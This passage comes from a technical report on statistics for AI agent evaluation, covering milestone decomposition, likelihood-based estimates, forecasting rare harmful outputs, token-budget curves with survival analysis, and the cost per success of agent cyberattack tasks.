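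Wiedmann and colleagues handled this by separately reporting how often a run made a genuine attempt and how the scores varied among the runs that did. They also reported how often a run finished, because 19% of all runs and 38% of those on the RNA task ended without a score. A pass/fail record would count those runs as fails, but an average of the available scores would leave them out, so an agent could look good because its worst runs never finished.

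Noise also biases the result when an agent tests many solutions and keeps the best-scoring one. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If they had all been equally fast and the agent had timed each one once, the best would have appeared about three standard deviations faster than it really was. METR therefore did at least 40 reruns of every solution claimed as progress, which reduces measurement noise by a factor of about six. These reruns cost money, so the evaluator should include them in the price of a graded score.

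## Estimating success that is too rare to observe

Suppose an agent passes a task 0.81% of the time, or about once in 123 runs. An evaluator who does 200 runs has a 20% chance of seeing no passes and a 32% chance of seeing exactly one. If all 200 runs fail, the evaluator can say that the success rate is probably below 1.5%, but it might be 1% or one in a million.

That difference matters if the task is something like breaking into a company's network. Someone who runs the agent 500 times has a 98% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 0.81%, and a 0.05% chance if it is one in a million. Partial credit can show that the agent gets halfway, but not how likely it is to finish. To estimate that, evaluators have tried splitting the task into parts that the agent is more likely to complete, and using the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs.

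### Splitting the task into stages

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator picks milestones that the agent has to pass in order, prepares a copy of the environment as it would look after each one, and starts separate runs from each copy. Each run continues only until the agent passes the next milestone or fails. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates:

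p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Here p₂ is the chance of passing milestone 2 for an agent that has already passed milestone 1, and so on up to the last milestone, k.

Suppose the 0.81% task has four milestones and the agent has a 30% chance at each, since 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The evaluator does 50 runs per milestone and can expect about 15 passes at each. For one milestone, the variance of the estimated rate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

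(1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢpᵢ) = 0.7 / (50 × 0.3) = 0.047

Multiplying independent estimates approximately adds their relative variances. The total for the four milestones is 0.187, and its square root gives a relative standard error of 43%. For 200 full runs, the relative variance is 0.9919 / (200 × 0.0081) = 0.612, so the relative standard error is 78%. The evaluator would need about 656 full runs to match the milestone estimate. Including the small terms the approximation omits raises the milestone estimate's error to 45% and lowers the number of full runs needed to 612.

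The improvement comes from spreading attempts evenly across the milestones. In 200 full runs, the agent attempts the first milestone 200 times, the second about 60 times, the third 18 times and the last only five or six times, so most of the money goes on measuring the first milestone. The milestone method makes 50 attempts at each, and these attempts are also shorter than full runs.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance of the estimate if the method's assumptions hold and each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would have had. The next table applies splitting to the same 0.81% task. The runs in each row cost as much as 50 complete passes through the task, assuming all stages cost the same and a failed full run costs as much as a successful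 one.

| Number of milestones | Success rate at each | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole task) | 0.81% | 156% |
| 2 | 9% | 64% |
| 4 | 30% | 43% |
| 8 | 55% | 36% |
| 16 | 74% | 34% |

Using more than about four milestones helps little, and someone has to build each extra starting point. If preparing an environment makes a short run cost nearly as much as a long one, extra milestones can make the estimate less precise. With 200 stage runs in total, eight milestones would get 25 runs each, and the relative standard error would rise to 51%.

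The method can also give an upper limit on the success rate when the agent never passes any milestone. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out this limit in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. With ten fails at each of four milestones, their method implies with 97.5% confidence that an uninterrupted run of the task succeeds less than once in about 16,600 tries. Forty failed full runs would only put the success rate below 8.8% at the same confidence. The limit from the milestones is almost 1,500 times lower, but all of that improvement depends on whether multiplying the milestone pass rates is valid.

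### What the multiplication assumes

The formula counts only successes that reach every milestone in the set order. This is reasonable for setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of the tasks Phuong and colleagues used, because the agent can hardly generate an address before installing the software and creating the wallet. But an agent can fix five unrelated bugs in any order, so if the evaluator requires one particular order, the estimate leaves out nearly all the ways to succeed.

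The prepared starting points also have to resemble the states the agent would reach by itself. The estimate could be too high if a human's tidy code is easier to continue than the agent's own, or too low if the human's code follows a plan the agent doesn't understand.

Multiplying the pass rates for each milestone can also give a wrong estimate when runs differ in a way that lasts from one milestone to the next. Suppose half of all runs begin with a sound plan and pass each of four milestones 60% of the time, while the other half begin with a hopeless plan and never pass any. The agent passes the whole task in 0.5 × 0.6⁴ of its runs, or 6.5%. If the agent chooses a new plan at every prepared starting point, the evaluator measures a 30% pass rate at each milestone and multiplies these to get 0.81%, one-eighth of the true rate.

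An evaluator can avoid this by starting later stages from states that the agent reached in successful runs, as Højmark and colleagues did. In the example, all of those states come from runs with the sound plan, so the estimate is 0.3 × 0.6³, the correct 6.5%. But 50 runs at 30% leave only about 15 saved states, so the next 50 runs have to reuse them. If those 15 happen to be poor, success rates fall in every later stage, and the 43% error calculated above is too small.

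For their limits, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have the stricter requirement that the agent's chance of reaching the next milestone in a real attempt never exceed its chance from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. They point out that the milestone runs don't test this.

The limit also changes when an agent can try again. Suppose a developer has the same record of ten fails at each of four milestones and wants the chance of completing the task to stay below 1%. If every fail sends the agent back to the beginning, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' analytic limit allows 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports only ten attempts. Real agents can often save their work, so a limit on one uninterrupted run may be a poor guide to what an agent could do in a week.

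### Reference solutions and expert help

If the agent never passes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use a method they call expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gave each. A human expert goes down the list and chooses the first one likely to make progress. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the task is done.

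The expert's choices provide information that the model lacked, so Phuong and colleagues count the help in bits. Choosing the action at position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The first action on the list costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the tenth about 6.8. To turn the total into a success rate, they halve the probability once for every bit:

p = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

These factors sum to 1 over an infinite list of positions, so they can serve as a prior for how often each position will hold the right action. This prior is the same for every task and model.

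When expert help fails too, the last resort is a reference solution, a complete set of actions written by a person. The evaluator feeds it to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model would produce exactly that solution.

Calculating the probability that a model produces a reference solution requires no successful runs, but the result can be tiny. If the solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the solution's probability is about one in 1.4 billion. The true success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct solutions, including those that differ only in the name of a variable. The reference solution's probability is therefore only a lower limit on the success rate, but someone deciding whether a model is safe usually needs an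 upper limit.

### How the estimates compare with measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method and expert best-of-N on tasks that agents pass often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. They used ten short tasks, four of them adapted from GAIA, with two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o agents did six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 agents did the other four. The researchers did 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs for each milestone.

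A full run passed under strict scoring only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, as the method assumes. The more realistic scoring required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Measured, strict scoring | Measured, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 27% | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
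| Scavenger hunt through files | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Freon volumes | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Under strict scoring, the milestone estimates were good, with the measured rate outside the method's 97.5% limits on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the upper limit on seven. Two of those seven differences could be noise from having only 100 runs, but others, such as the scavenger hunt, are far above the limit. Højmark and colleagues explain that the milestones cover only some of the routes to a correct answer. They chose tasks with a natural order, so they expect a larger bias on messier tasks.

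The results provide less evidence about rare successes, which the method is meant to estimate, because nine of the ten tasks had measured success rates of 20% or more. On the tenth, a program that the agent had to change twice, the milestone estimate was 0.1%, but the agent got the final answer right in three of 100 runs. That would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 0.1%, so the estimate was too low by a factor of perhaps 30.

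Expert best-of-N was worse. Its estimates were below the measured success rates on all ten tasks and had little relation to them, because the method counts at least one bit of help per step even when the agent needs none. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent submits 1, then keeps doubling the number and submitting the result, for eight submissions in all. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the reported estimate was 0.4%. This is (1/2)⁸, which the formula gives if the expert accepts the first proposal every time.

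Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert these bits into a success rate. Adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, doesn't change how often the agent passes. But each step adds a bit, so with enough of them the easy task needs as many bits as a very hard one. The paper also compares the method to importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. The correction has to use the true probability of each choice. If nearly every proposal would have made progress, the correction factor for that step should be close to 1, but in expert best-of-N it is never above 1/2.

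Both methods err toward underestimating success, which is dangerous because a developer could release a model after an estimate that is far too low. Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from physics and chemistry, including weighted ensemble sampling, in which an evaluator would start many copies of a run, each with an equal share of the probability. When a copy gets further than the rest, the evaluator duplicates it and splits its share between the duplicates. When too many copies are at the same point, the evaluator keeps some at random and gives them the shares of those it discards. The estimated success rate is the sum of the shares of all the copies that pass, whatever route they took. This still requires saving and copying the whole environment, and poor measures of progress would make the estimate noisy. Højmark and colleagues didn't test it on agents.

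### Smooth progress and sudden success

If an evaluator knows the successful output in advance, they can compute its probability from the model's token probabilities by running the model on it once, without having to sample a success. With sampling, they would need about three million outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output even once.

These probabilities can also reveal progress that a pass rate hides. Language models have sometimes seemed to acquire abilities suddenly as they got larger, which researchers call emergence. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of these jumps came from scoring answers as all right or all wrong. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that when they gave credit for each correct digit in addition problems, the models improved gradually.

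The probabilities of getting each token right multiply, as they do for milestones. If a model has to get ten tokens right and has the same independent chance at each, its success rate is that chance to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each token right, a pass/fail test with 100 questions would probably show no passes. At 70%, it would probably show only a few. So the model would appear to learn the task suddenly, even if its chance of getting each token right had risen steadily.

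Not everyone accepts that emergence is only a matter of scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the jumps disappear under other measures, and objects that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo set a very high bar for calling a result emergent, which would make emergence look rare. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo allowed for some real discontinuities. A rise in success rate from 3% to 60% is also a real change for users, however gradual the underlying progress. The scoring argument is most useful for forecasting, because it gives evaluators a reason to look for a quantity that starts changing before the pass rate does.

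That quantity may still predict passes poorly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores and the amount of computing used to train them. When the score was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions in one science benchmark had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided that probability by the total for all the choices, only about 40% did. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

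Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong choices, which fluctuate as models grow. Suppose a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong choice 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives the same two choices 6% and 8%. The probability of the correct choice has tripled, but the model now gets the question wrong. Using a graded score, such as the squared error of the probabilities, didn't make the results predictable again, because it depends on the same wrong choices.

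### Perplexity as a measure of general progress

Instead of looking at one answer, developers can measure how well a model predicts a large body of text that it hasn't seen. They usually do this with the base model, before any further training teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

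log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n) / n

A lower number means better predictions. The average covers thousands of tokens, so it is far less noisy than a pass rate from a handful of runs.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave log-perplexities on the company's internal code for its models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use such figures to agree on common limits on development.

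| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that produced new mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms. These small changes accumulate over many tokens. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes an average stretch of 100 tokens about 3.3 million times as probable. No model became millions of times more likely to pass its tasks, which is another reason not to read the probability of a text as a success rate.

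OpenAI reports that the model at 0.76 began to solve open problems it had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. It was also unclear beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier values. So perplexity may indicate that new capabilities are coming, but evaluators can't use it to predict whether a model will pass a particular task.

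Perplexity can also miss large improvements. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet METR's estimated time horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2. Most of that progress must have come from later training and from letting models reason before they answer. OpenAI lists this as one of the measure's weaknesses, since reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

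Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because they divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, whose negative logarithm is 80, but one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predicted the passage equally well. Microsoft could report a figure comparable with OpenAI's, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data. As thezvi reports, Microsoft's AI chief suggested that other companies might have to use bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes. They would also need test data that none of their models had trained on.

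### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may worry about a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million but be able to test only a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviours by giving each test prompt a probability of producing them instead of a pass or fail.

One way to forecast a rare behaviour is to start by measuring the probability that each prompt produces it, which may be tiny. The next step is to take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and see how fast the probabilities rise towards the top of the list. A result from the statistics of extremes suggests that, near the top, the negative logarithm of the probability falls by a steady factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast comes from fitting that trend and extending it to the number of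 prompts expected in real use.

For example, suppose the best prompt in a typical hundred has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the best in a thousand has a 0.1% chance. The negative logarithms of these chances are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for the best in 10,000, which is a chance of about 0.6%, and once more gives 3.9 for the best in 100,000, or about 2%. So after testing only a thousand prompts, the evaluator would expect 100,000 to include one with about a 2% chance.

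Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts for the probability of one specific harmful answer were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

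A factor of 50 may still be useful when the alternative is a record of no failures. But the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of requests.

A model can give the same information in many different words, so the probability of one specific answer doesn't show how likely the model is to give that information. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts were then wrong by a factor of only about 1.5, but the test took at least a million answers. At $1.84 per run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a million agent runs would cost $1.84 million.

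Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by dropping unpromising prompts early or by importance sampling. Importance sampling needs a way to produce the rare behaviour more often while keeping the examples typical of the model. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests such methods on simple behaviours that a text search can detect, such as profanity or a switch of language. None was both efficient and faithful to the model's own behaviour. None of the training methods from earlier work beat simply sampling until enough real examples turn up and then training a copy of the model on them. For a very rare success, collecting those first examples takes most of the computation.

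### Why likelihoods are harder to use for agents

An agent's task usually has so many correct solutions that the probability of any one of them is a poor guide to the success rate. A model may even improve at the task while its probability for the reference solution falls, because it now assigns more probability to a different correct solution.

Hidden reasoning makes the calculation harder because a model can reach the same action through many different trains of thought. The probability of the action is the sum, over every possible train of thought, of the probability that the model produces that reasoning and then takes the action. Processing the action once without any reasoning gives the probability that the model would take it without thinking first, and the model may be a much weaker agent when it acts that way.

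The evaluator can instead let the model reason many times, read the probability of the correct action after each round of reasoning, and average the results. This removes the randomness in the final choice but not in the reasoning. If the reasoning settles the answer, each probability will be close to either 0 or 1 and will give the evaluator little more information than a pass or fail.

Outside evaluators may not be able to do even this, because they need access to the model's reasoning and to the probabilities it assigns to text they supply, and a developer can withhold both. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, could measure its Claude models and their base models. OpenAI hesitated to publish even its average perplexities, because competitors could learn from them where it stands. An evaluator without such access has to rely on full runs and milestones, and can check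 the milestone estimates on easier versions of the task that the agent passes often enough for its success rate to be measured.

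## Reading one run at every level of spending

An evaluator can learn more from a run by recording when the agent succeeded as well as whether it did. If an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens solves a task after 7 million, the same run would have passed with a budget of 10 million and failed with one of 5 million. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget, as long as the evaluator checks for success throughout the run.

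Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on a task ten times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Five runs succeed, after 2, 4, 7, 12 and 30 million tokens, and the other five reach the cap without succeeding. The success rate is 10% at 2.5 million tokens, 30% at 10 million and 50% at 50 million. If each run stops as soon as it succeeds, the ten runs use 305 million tokens. Running a separate set of ten at each of those three budgets would use about 413 million tokens, assuming the same results, and would give only three points on the curve of success rate against budget.

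But all the points come from the same ten runs, so an unlucky set lowers the whole curve. Even at 50 million tokens, the standard error is 16 percentage points.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write the curve as a formula. Each run i gets its final score sᵢ from the token count κᵢ at which it first reached that score, and zero before then. The curve at budget t is the average over all N runs:

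S(t) = (sum of sᵢ over runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

Checking for success is easy in a cybersecurity puzzle, where the agent must find a hidden piece of text. On other tasks, the agent has to submit an answer and then keep working. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In half of the runs, they told the agent whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that it had been saved. Without that feedback, the agent could replace a right answer with a wrong one. They credited the best submission in both cases, so these curves show whether an agent found a correct answer, even if it would have handed in a different one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most of their benchmarks.

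### Runs that stop too soon

A run that reaches its cap without succeeding is censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than the cap. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and their methods, known as survival analysis, also work for runs with different budgets.

Suppose the evaluator had saved money by capping five of the ten runs at 10 million tokens and the rest at 50 million. The successes come at the same points as before, but three of the unsolved runs end at 10 million tokens and two at 50 million. Counting all five as fails gives a success rate of 50% at 50 million tokens. That is probably too low, because the three runs stopped at 10 million might have succeeded with more tokens. Using only the runs with the larger cap gives 60% but discards half of the data.

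The Kaplan–Meier method uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each success, the evaluator divides the number of successes, d, by the number of runs still going just before it, n. The chance of remaining unsolved is then

(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

| Tokens used | Runs still going | Successes | Estimated chance of remaining unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 million | 9 | 1 | 80% |
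| 7 million | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 12 million | 4 | 1 | 52.5% |
| 30 million | 3 | 1 | 35% |

The estimated success rate at 50 million tokens is therefore 65%. The last two rows depend on only four runs, so the end of the curve is less certain than the beginning.

The method assumes that the capped runs would have done about as well as the ones that continued. This is reasonable if the evaluator assigned the caps at random, but not if harder tasks got larger budgets. The assumption also fails if runs stop because they are going badly. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a language model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. On three of their benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way. Agents also stop on their own. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that some agents given ten hours to train a model stopped after two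 to four hours on average.

If the agent gave up, counting the run as a fail at every larger budget, as McFadyen and colleagues do, gives a cautious estimate. Treating the run as censored probably gives an estimate that is too high. If the three short runs in the example had ended this way, the evaluator could report both estimates, 50% and 65%. No method can show what the remaining runs would have done beyond 50 million tokens.

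### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) ten times on each task in five benchmarks. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the agent could continue. The researchers compared success at their caps with success at the budgets other evaluators typically use.

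| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

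The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The software gains look small because the typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, with the academic questions capped at 5 million. AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but either way most of the improvement on software came at budgets smaller than those McFadyen and colleagues used as their starting point.

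On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, although the cap was over 600 times higher. This may be because the agents had no tools and nothing to test a medical answer against, whereas an agent repairing software can run its code and correct mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the grading might also explain the plateau.

They also used earlier cybersecurity results from AISI, with caps of 50 million tokens on 71 short puzzles and 100 million on the 32-step network attack. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in the full set of 71. The exact share depends on luck, since a task whose fastest solution in five attempts took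 12 million tokens might take only 8 million in a sixth. But the success rate also rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, which is harder to explain by luck. Even with the 50-million cap, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

A small token budget can also make AI progress look slower than it is. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed cap affects them most, and newer models are the most likely to solve them if allowed to continue. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger cap, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

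Published scores often omit the information needed to account for this. Of the 61 sources on these benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit.

#### Human time and tokens

AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve them. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found a power law:

tokens = k × (human time)^α

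The constant k depends on the kind of task, and AISI gives the exponent α as roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if the exponent is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if it is 0.7.

AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise faster than the stated exponent implies. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens and the exponent is 1, an hour-long task takes 300,000 and a 40-hour task takes 12 million. The figures would fit better if the exponent described how human time grows with tokens, but AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis.

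The cap may also affect the exponent. A task appears in the data only if some agent solved it, so the data omit long tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows but include equally long tasks that need fewer. This makes the relationship between task length and tokens look flatter than it is. Evaluators could reduce the error by including unsolved tasks as censored observations.

Even a rough law helps an evaluator choose a budget and interpret rising costs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that agents may use more tokens because they complete larger tasks or because they spend more on the same task relative to its human cost. If the exponent is 1, a longer task costs more, but the agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same.

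### Many attempts instead of one

An evaluator can also divide a large budget among several attempts. In the first example, a run of 10 million tokens has a 30% chance of success. Five such runs use no more than one run of 50 million, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%

compared with 50% for the single long run. This calculation is valid because all the runs are on the same task. If the ten runs had been on ten different tasks, the early successes might simply have been the easy ones, and starting again on the others might achieve little.

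*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once, grows with the number of attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. With a 15.9% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts. The problems it never solved probably had success rates below about 1.2%. Across several models and kinds of task, coverage kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude, often by a similar amount with each tenfold increase.

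A correct answer among 250 is useful only if something can identify it. Unit tests can do this for code, and a proof checker can for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues found that where no automatic check existed, choosing the most common answer, or the one another model rated highest, stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

The check also has to be very accurate. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that can't solve a task has a 92% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in 250 attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten runs instead of using it for one, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. They examined the risk of false passes and found that their judge had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so such errors could explain about half a percentage point of the gain.

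On HealthBench, success rose from 50% to 78%, with any score above 0.38 counting as a success. Some of that gain is probably noise, because the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but that is true only of an average, not of the best of ten. If an answer deserves 0.30 and the errors follow a bell curve, the judge would score it above 0.38 about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The true effect is smaller because errors on the same conversation tend to go in the same direction.

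Dividing the budget helped less on the tasks with tools, by 3 to 6 points on average. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, probably because each run needed many tokens before it could make progress.

### The price of a success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of independent attempts before the first success, including the successful one, is 1/p. The expected cost is therefore

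expected cost per success = c / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare models by the price of a correct answer. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies it to cyberattacks. If each attempt costs $1 and 1% succeed, an attacker can expect to pay about $100 for a success, even though a 1% success rate sounds like almost no ability. On one of Irregular's challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success.

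The estimate is imprecise when successes are rare. If one run in 100 succeeds at $1 each, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.025% to 5.4%, so the expected cost could be from about $18 to $4,000. If no runs succeed, the formula gives an infinite expected cost, but the evaluator can still set a lower limit. After n straight failures, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost is probably more than a third of the money spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 without a success can conclude that the expected cost is probably above about $3,300, while one who stops after $2 learns almost nothing about it.

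The cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops unsuccessful runs. The table uses the ten runs from the first example.

| Budget per run | Successes in ten runs | Total tokens used | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 10 million | no successes |
| 2.5 million | 1 | 24.5 million | 24.5 million |
| 5 million | 2 | 46 million | 23 million |
| 10 million | 3 | 83 million | 28 million |
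| 20 million | 4 | 145 million | 36 million |
| 50 million | 5 | 305 million | 61 million |

AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult challenges. Few runs succeed when the budget is too small, and when it is too large the evaluator keeps paying for runs that have already gone wrong. The cheapest way to get one success in this example is to restart after about 5 million tokens, but the evaluator needs the longer runs to find that out.

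In Irregular's second challenge, the average run cost $40.18 and 4.16% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $965. Successful runs, however, cost only $7.15 on average. If there were 24 runs and one succeeded, which roughly matches the reported rate, stopping every run at $10 would have reduced the total to about $237. Reporting only the $965 would therefore make the attack look about four times as expensive as it needed to be.

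Expected cost is most useful for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular notes that it matters less when one failed attempt would alert the defenders, because the attacker needs a high chance of success on the first try. Real attackers may have better or worse tools than the evaluator, and a price in dollars becomes outdated when tokens get cheaper.

### Spending as much as a person would

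On a task with a graded score, an evaluator can compare an agent's spending curve with a human one. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the largest budget x at which the agent's score still matches or beats a person's:

expenditure horizon = largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The continuous time horizon uses the agent's score at one budget, but this measure uses the whole curve. It suits tasks where agents lead at small budgets and people overtake them at larger ones. If the agent leads at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

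METR calculated expenditure horizons from its July 2026 NanoGPT speedrun test, which limited each run to $10,000, by assuming that people need about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to Claude Opus 4.8's $3,300. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person would each have achieved an improvement of about 1.3%. With $10,000, a person would be expected to reach about 4%, while Opus 4.8 reached only about 1.5%.

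GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains had vanished on rechecking, had horizons of $0, while the other four models had horizons of $600 or more. To draw the curves, METR rechecked the solutions that had seemed to make progress and the three best solutions from each $500 of spending. When scores are noisy, reading a run at every budget requires many extra measurements.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

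| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The ranking changes in the first row, and the $14,400 figure is beyond the range METR tested. METR reports only one run per model. Its error bands cover noise in timing the solutions, but not the chance that a second run would have found different solutions. The difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could therefore be due to luck.

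Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was inefficient. But a cheaper setup might not change the horizons much. If Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.3% after $1,000 and then stopped improving, the human line would still have matched it at $3,300.

Running the agent twice would not double the gain, according to METR, because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run would find few that the first had missed. These agents mostly tried adjusting settings. The formula c/p doesn't apply here because it gives the cost of one success, not of a series of different improvements.

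### When the agent knows its budget

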